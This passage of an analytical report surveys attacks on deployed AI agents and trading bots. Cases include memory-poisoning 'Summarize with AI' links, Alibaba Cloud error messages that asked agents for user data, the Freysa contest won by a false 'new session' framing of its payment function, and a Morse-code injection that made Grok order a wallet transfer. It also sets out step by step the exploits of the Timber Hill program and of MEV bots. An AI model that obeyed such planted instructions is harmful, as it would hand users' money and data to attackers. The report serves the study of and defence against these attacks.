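The same article describes another attack from October, in which someone put a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. It stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor. The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded and sent details about the user's computer to the attacker. This didn't require fooling a model, and an attacker who can tamper with an agent's software has little need to search for words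 that would mislead it.

### Companies that plant instructions

Legitimate businesses also try to influence agents. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to memory, it may favor the company in later conversations on other topics.

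Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email over 60 days. It found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. In most of the published examples, the company asks the assistant to remember a website as an authority on its subject. In the most aggressive requests, companies tried to store complete advertisements, with lists of product features.

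Microsoft traced the practice to free tools. One, CiteMET, supplies ready-made code for the buttons, and another generates the links. Their promoters advertise them as a way to get a website into an assistant's memory. A company that installs such a tool is an opportunistic attacker because it is reusing a known trick, even if it sees the button as ordinary promotion.

Unlike text hidden in a web page, these requests reach the assistant as if its user had typed them, so training it to distrust instructions in outside material may not help. But Microsoft found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behavior. Its post doesn't estimate how many assistants stored the instructions or how many purchases the instructions changed.

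Planted recommendations are probably easier to find than attempted thefts, because they have to name the company they favor and the companies have little reason to hide. But Microsoft found them by looking for links with requests to "remember" something, so it would have missed a seller who optimized the wording of an ordinary product description. In the simulated markets, sellers gained sales by rewording their descriptions this way, without giving the buying agent any instructions.

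The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026, a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud was sending instructions to agents in error messages. The developer's agent had been using the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when its requests began to fail. Some of the error messages contained more than 7,000 characters of English text asking the agent for its name and model, the task and instructions its user had given it, and the user's login name, email and internet address.

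The developer found that Alibaba Cloud's own servers sent the messages, and only in reply to requests with the tool's exact identifying label. A small change to the label brought back ordinary errors. Another user couldn't reproduce the behavior.

Alibaba Cloud said this was a security measure to distinguish ordinary use from automated abuse, not an attempt to promote anything, and that a high rate of requests from the user's agent had triggered it. That explanation is incomplete, since the developer got the same reply to a single request. The company promised to stop sending such prompts. There is no sign that any agent sent the information.

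Google's scan would never have found these messages, because they existed only as replies to one tool. A thief could similarly evade such a scan by showing a harmless page to people and web crawlers and serving the injection only to agents.

### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

Reports of rising "AI attacks" often concern criminals who use AI rather than target it. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security agency, announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used programs whose AI agents look for ways into a network, and that these programs were originally built for authorized security testing. The attackers ran them on cheap open models, or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers.

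*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes automated attempts to break into ordinary computer systems, namely services that organizations had connected to the internet. Some caused outages, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

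This statement therefore includes no count of attacks on AI agents, and combining it with Google's 32% would mix two different trends. It is still relevant to who might attack agents later, because an attacker who can run an AI agent against a company's servers can also run one against the company's shopping agent. In Google DeepMind's tests, the models that were better at hacking were mostly better at prompt injection too.

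The NCSC's findings also show that making search easier doesn't necessarily lead to new kinds of attack. These criminals used programs that could try one approach after another with little effort to find old, unfixed weaknesses. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much. If the same holds for attacks on agents, attackers will first use automation to try known injections on many more agents, including those with few users.

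### The degree of pressure on record

The attacks on agents differ in how closely they fit their targets and in what we know about the results:

| Attack | Intended target | Tailoring to the target | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in Google's scan | Any AI system that reads the page | Very little | Not measured |
| Fake license key | Coding agents that can pay | Fits the agent's task | 4 of 26 models paid in a test |
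| Fake DeBank site | Agents that recommend websites | Fits the agent's task | 2 of 26 models misled in a test |
| Instruction file | Codex | Uses Codex's own settings | Security software stopped the installation |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Several popular assistants | Ready-made requests | Varied, with no count of affected users |
| Alibaba Cloud's error messages | Agents using its tool | Sent only to that tool | No sign that an agent complied |

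None of these records counts successful attacks on people's agents. Companies can find an injection on a website without knowing whether any agent has read it. An agent's owner may not notice a successful attack either, particularly if the agent's final answer looks normal, as it had to in Gray Swan's second contest. The records therefore show that people are trying to attack agents, but they can't show how often attacks on agents in use succeed.

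The companies that publish these findings also choose which ones to publish. Zscaler, Forcepoint and Forever Security sell protection, so they have a reason to publicize alarming examples. Google and Microsoft sell AI products as well as security, so they have a reason to withhold embarrassing attacks on their own assistants. These incentives don't make the individual findings false, but they leave the number of attacks uncertain. The four striking cases in a year could be the only ones, or there could have been thousands that nobody discovered or disclosed.

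Within those limits, the record suggests that deployed agents face opportunistic attacks. Most of the attackers wrote a simple text or took one from a ready-made tool, put it where agents might read it and waited. The instruction file for Codex shows more preparation, and the August reports suggest that better tools are coming. None of these cases is good evidence that an attacker repeatedly tested a deployed agent, or a copy of it, and used the results to improve the attack.

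We would also expect opportunism from the "work-averse" attackers that Allodi and colleagues described, as long as simple attacks still work. Those attacks could stop working as owners move to the newest models, which already resist nearly all the attacks reused from human contests. Attackers will probably need a new trick or a different route to steal from an agent built on such a model.

The clearest sign of an optimized adversary would be a series of injections, each slightly different from the last, sent to the same agent from accounts that do nothing else. The companies that host agents could look for this in their logs, but website scans can't detect it. An attacker who practiced on a downloaded model would leave no such evidence, and the first injection anyone saw might follow thousands of private attempts.

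## Cases of exploited trading programs and agents that hold money

Companies that report attacks on AI agents seldom know how the attacker prepared or how much money the attack earned. Court judgments and public records of cryptocurrency transactions sometimes include both details. They describe people who learned how a particular trading program would react and used that to take its money, in one case as early as 2007. Since 2024, people have also talked language-model agents into giving away cryptocurrency.

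### The market maker in Oslo

Timber Hill, part of the US broker Interactive Brokers, ran a market-making program on the Oslo stock exchange. The program offered all day to buy certain shares and to sell them at a slightly higher price, aiming to earn the difference.

In late 2007 and early 2008, two Norwegian day traders who didn't know each other noticed the same habit. Whenever somebody bought from the program, it raised both prices, however few shares the buyer had taken. Whenever somebody sold to it, it lowered both. Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's Supreme Court, describes how they used this:

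1. The trader bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's normal selling price. The program raised its prices.
2. The trader bought a few more shares at the new price, and the program raised its prices again. The trader repeated this several times.
3. The trader sold all the shares back to the program at its raised buying price.

Suppose the program starts by buying at 99 kroner and selling at 100, and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade. With these invented numbers, one round might go as follows:

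| Trader's action | Price per share | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 2,000 shares | 100.00 | 99.50 | 100.50 |
| Buys 100 | 100.50 | 100.00 | 101.00 |
| Buys 100 | 101.00 | 100.50 | 101.50 |
| Buys 100 | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |
| Buys 100 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Buys 100 | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| Sells 1,250 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Sells 1,250 | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |

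The trader pays 250,750 kroner for 2,500 shares and sells them for 254,375, a profit of 3,625 kroner before fees. The method works because the trader buys most of the shares before the price moves, then pushes it up with small purchases. It would fail against a program that moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded, because selling 2,500 shares would lower the price as much as buying them had raised it. The trader would then lose the gap between the buying and selling prices.

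The traders had no copy of the program to practice on, so they learned how it behaved by trading against it. One of them told a Norwegian newspaper, as Information Age reports, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." After each trade, they also received confirmation that Timber Hill was on the other side. They chose three shares that few other people were trading and finished each round within minutes, before anyone could disturb the pattern. They still lost money on some rounds.

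Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 rounds and the other with 30. Together they had made about 399,000 kroner before fees (roughly $75,000 at the time), or about 5,500 kroner a round. Police counted more than 2,200 transactions, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*.

The exchange's surveillance system raised several automatic alarms from December 2007 onward. In February 2008 the exchange assigned someone to the case, and on March 14 it briefly halted trading in one of the shares because its price was swinging so much. The program kept trading in the same way throughout this period.

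### Why the court acquitted the traders

A district court convicted both traders in 2010 and gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeals court acquitted them the next year, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

The judges agreed that the trades fit the wording of Norway's ban on market manipulation, because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. They disagreed about an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers hadn't meant to punish. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, applied the exception with some doubt and gave several reasons:

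- Experts and other people in the market considered the method acceptable.
- The traders acted openly and gave no false information.
- They were small and could do little harm to the market as a whole.
- They helped remove an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices this way.
- A firm might sensibly choose a simple program and accept occasional losses to people who figure it out, because a better program could cost more.

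Judge Tønder dissented. He argued that a person who traded as badly as the program would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program would continue until somebody responsible for it discovered the flaw, so the traders could keep going for months. He thought they should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator instead of using it dozens of times.

Tønder's argument applies equally to an AI agent that doesn't learn from its losses.

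### Bots that trade around other people's trades

Some automated traders profit by exploiting other people's orders. On Ethereum, a public blockchain that records cryptocurrency transactions, many orders are visible before they go through. If a large purchase is about to raise a token's price, a bot can buy the token first and sell it right afterward. For example, it might buy at $10.00, let the customer buy at $10.20 and sell at $10.30. Traders call this a sandwich attack. It is one way to earn maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available from choosing the sequence of transactions.

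A sandwich bot is also easy to bait, because it will react to almost any order that looks profitable. Someone can get it to buy a particular token by placing a large order for that token. The bot normally avoids a loss because it sells the token right away. If someone could stop that sale, the bot would be left holding the token.

Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, exploited trading programs called MEV bots in April 2023. The US Department of Justice said in 2024 that they had planned for months and learned how their targets traded. According to the indictment, as CoinDesk (2024) describes it, they set up 16 validators, the computers that add new blocks of transactions to Ethereum, and targeted three traders who ran the bots. They used bait orders to find out what the bots would do.

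Most validators let specialized firms arrange the transactions in a block, using a program called MEV-Boost. A go-between called a relay passes the finished block to the validator. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains how the brothers got around it:

1. They placed eight bait orders, and the bots prepared trades around them.
2. Their validator signed the block's header, a summary of its contents, with two important fields set to zero.
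3. The relay didn't check those fields and handed over the contents.
4. The brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own before the block became final.

The bots spent about $25 million on tokens that hardly anybody traded, and the brothers ended up with the money. In an example prosecutors showed at trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens. The whole exchange took about 12 seconds.

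The brothers used the bait to exploit the bots' strategy and the invalid header to exploit the relay software that the bots relied on. Without the flaw in the relay, the bots would probably have sold their tokens and made money from the brothers' orders. The brothers could have exploited the flaw without the bait, but only to tamper with whatever trades happened to be in the block. Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots* notes that developers have since fixed the software. The fix blocked this way of trapping the bots but didn't make their behavior less predictable.

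### The Peraire-Bueno prosecution

Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 on charges that included wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. After a three-week trial in 2025, the jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports. On November 16, 2026, she acquitted both brothers, and there will be no retrial.

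Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to its recipient. The two fields were false, but the relay never read them, so Clarke found that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient." According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also noted that the brothers hadn't traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct.

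The ruling doesn't make such schemes legal. Clarke decided only whether the evidence could support the charges, and said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or committed some other crime. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she compared the case with Avraham Eisenberg's, who had exploited the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in 2022. A court threw out Eisenberg's wire fraud conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved a material false statement. It overturned two other convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that the offenses took place in New York (WilmerHale, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, 2025).

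### A trap built for one bot

In June 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from a bot called JaredFromSubway using only a weakness in the bot itself, whereas the brothers had needed a flaw in other people's software. Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks, cites an estimate in *The Predator Becomes the Prey* that this bot had carried out 70% of all sandwich attacks on Ethereum.

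The attack relied on approvals. Before trading a token on Ethereum, a bot usually has to approve another program to take up to a set amount from its wallet. If the program takes less, the rest of the approval stays open until the bot cancels it, and JaredFromSubway never checked for leftover approvals.

The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that the attacker spent several weeks deploying fake tokens and setting up markets for them. The prices in these markets differed just enough for the bot to see a profit. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* reconstructs what happened next:

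1. The bot made a small trade and earned about $4. The fake token took everything the bot had approved, as an honest one would, so no permission remained.
2. The attacker waited for nearly a day.
3. The attacker then switched the fake tokens to a second mode, in which they let the bot profit but left its approvals unused.
4. When enough approvals had built up, the attacker used them all in one transaction.

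Blockaid counted 423 approvals that the bot granted in 42 transactions. The earliest were for about $12 each and the largest for about $160,000. Every bait trade left the bot with slightly more money, so an owner who watched only its profits would have seen nothing wrong.

Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* reports that the bot's operator sent the attacker a message asking for about half the money back within 48 hours and threatening legal action otherwise. The attacker instead put much of the money through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from.

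This attacker comes close to being an optimized adversary, having tailored the trap to one target and tested it with small sums before risking larger ones. It isn't clear how the attacker found the flaw. Every Ethereum transaction is public, and this operator's two bots had made 6.4 million of them. The attacker might have spotted the unused approvals by reading those records, in which case the small trades only confirmed that the trap worked.

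### People who paid to persuade an agent

In November 2024, the developers of a language-model agent called Freysa invited the public to try to take its money. Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and most of each fee went into the pot. The fee started at about $10 and rose to about $450 by the end.

Freysa resisted 481 messages before the sender of the 482nd won the pot, then worth about $47,000. The sender told Freysa that it was in a new session with new rules, and that the function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money. The sender then offered a $100 contribution. Freysa called the function to accept the money, which paid out the entire pot.

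The 195 participants could read one another's messages, so everyone could learn from each failed attempt. They had no private copy for testing that was certain to behave like the real agent. At $450 a message, trying for a $47,000 prize was worthwhile only for someone who expected at least about a 1% chance of success. The fee discouraged random guessing, but the growing prize made careful attempts more attractive.

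The winning message worked much like the injections that beat published defenses a year later. It gave Freysa a false description of the payment function, under which making the payment did not break its rule against giving money away.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers questions on the social network X. Bankrbot, a separate program, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in X posts. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's.

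In March 2025, Grok issued 17 new tokens through Bankrbot, one of which reached a total market value of $30 million, according to OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). In response, Bankrbot's developers blocked Grok from their service, but by May 2026 Bankrbot was acting on Grok's posts again.

On May 4, 2026, someone used this connection to take three billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet. The attacker first gave the wallet a digital membership card that let the wallet make larger or more varied transfers, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Grok's translation was an instruction to Bankrbot to send the tokens, and Bankrbot sent them.

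BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes the Bankr team's confirmation that a prompt injection had made Grok issue the token transfer. The tokens were worth about $174,000 at the time, although OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker sold them quickly, and the attacker's X account disappeared within minutes. ThreatCluster reports that the attacker returned 80% of the money after being identified and contacted.

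CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* locates the weakness in the handoff between Grok and Bankrbot, where Bankrbot treated Grok's text as authorization to pay. Testing either agent alone might not have revealed this, because translating Morse code, as Grok did, is harmless, and Bankrbot was supposed to obey whoever controlled the account.

Morse code was a known way to hide instructions from a chatbot, so the attacker may not have had to search for the wording. Combining it with the membership card took some knowledge of Bankrbot. Grok answers in public, so the attacker could also have practiced translations on it with little effort before naming Bankrbot. The number of attempts before the theft is unclear.

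### How the cases compare with the attack on KataGo

| Case | Access to the target | Known tries | Money taken | Target's response | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Hill, 2007–08 | Live trading | 72 rounds in the charges | About 399,000 kroner | Same habit for months | Acquittal, 3–2 |
| Ethereum bots, 2023 | Live bots and public transactions | Test baits, then eight orders | About $25 million | Developers fixed MEV-Boost afterward | Mistrial, then acquittal |
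| Freysa, 2024 | Paid messages, all public | 482 messages | About $47,000 | Resisted 481 messages | None, since the owners invited it |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 | Public posts | Unclear | About $174,000, mostly returned | None before the transfer | No prosecution known |
| JaredFromSubway, 2026 | Live bot and public transactions | 42 transactions with approvals | About $7.5 million | Kept granting approvals | Attacker unidentified |

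In all five cases the attacker gained what the target lost, as in Go. None of the attackers had to find a buyer for stolen data or recruit a money mule, because the target handed over money or something the attacker could quickly sell. The attackers also got feedback nearly as clear as the score of a Go game, since Timber Hill's prices moved at once and an Ethereum trade either went through or didn't.

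Unlike the Go researchers, the attackers are not known to have had a full private copy of the target, and they made only tens or hundreds of recorded attempts. They succeeded because the weaknesses were simple. A person could understand Timber Hill's pricing rule after a few trades, but KataGo's trouble with rings was harder to understand.

The targets also stayed the same long enough for attackers to exploit them. Timber Hill's program repeated its mistake for about four months, and JaredFromSubway was still granting approvals a few minutes before it lost the money. Freysa's attackers had only days, but they could share what they learned.

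In most of the cases, the attackers needed only ordinary actions. The Norwegian traders bought and sold shares, and the people who took money from Freysa and Grok wrote messages. JaredFromSubway's attacker created tokens designed to steal, but anyone on Ethereum may create tokens. Only the 2023 attack depended on a flaw in software outside the target, and it was the most profitable of the five.

### Whether the law deters attackers

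The risk of punishment means an attacker needs a larger gain to make an attack worthwhile. If a thief expects a 5% chance of a penalty as bad as losing $1 million, the attack has to earn $50,000 more. The acquittals suggest that people who exploit trading programs have had a low chance of conviction. But being prosecuted is still a hardship. The Norwegian traders waited more than four years for a final judgment, and the Peraire-Bueno brothers spent two and a half years under indictment.

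Neither acquittal gives much protection to someone who robs a shopping agent. The majority in the Norwegian case relied on the traders' openness, their small size and the approval of other people in the market, and two of the five judges would still have convicted them. A larger firm, or one that hid what it was doing, might have lost.

Clarke's reasoning also fits prompt injection poorly. The brothers' false fields didn't influence the relay, but a prompt injection works only if the agent acts on it. A user falsely told Freysa that its payment function received money, and that caused the payment. If a thief did the same to an agent whose owner hadn't invited the attempt, prosecutors would have a much better argument that the falsehood mattered. Courts would still have to decide whether deceiving a program counts as deceiving its owner.

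Clarke also described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use." Most shops and payment services have terms of use, and merchants usually have to identify themselves, so the law should deter a registered seller more than an anonymous thief. It offers little help against someone like JaredFromSubway's attacker, whom nobody has identified.

Stricter law could also penalize people who do nothing wrong. Toon quotes Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, which worried that the prosecutors' theory would have let the government write a code of conduct for validators. The Norwegian majority was similarly concerned about punishing investors for adapting to a predictable program. Much ordinary trading consists of guessing what others will do, so a rule that protected every badly designed agent would make some of it illegal.

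### Cases that stay hidden

We know about these five cases because the attacks worked and somebody noticed. A trap that no bot enters looks like any other unused token, and a trader who probes a market maker and finds no pattern has no reason to tell anyone. If 1,000 people had set traps for JaredFromSubway and only one had succeeded, the news reports would have been much the same as if only one person had tried.

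Some successful attacks must also have gone unreported. The Norwegian case began when the traders set off alarms at the exchange by moving prices sharply in thinly traded shares. Someone who took smaller amounts in more heavily traded shares might not have triggered any. Owners of exploited programs may also prefer to keep quiet, particularly when their own business is unpopular. Pearl (2026) notes in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* that only one of the three alleged victims ever came forward.

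These cases show that people can profit from studying a single automated agent, but not how often people try or how often they succeed. Only Freysa's record includes the failed attempts, and one message in 482 succeeded. But that rate comes from a contest whose organizers advertised a prize and asked people to attack.
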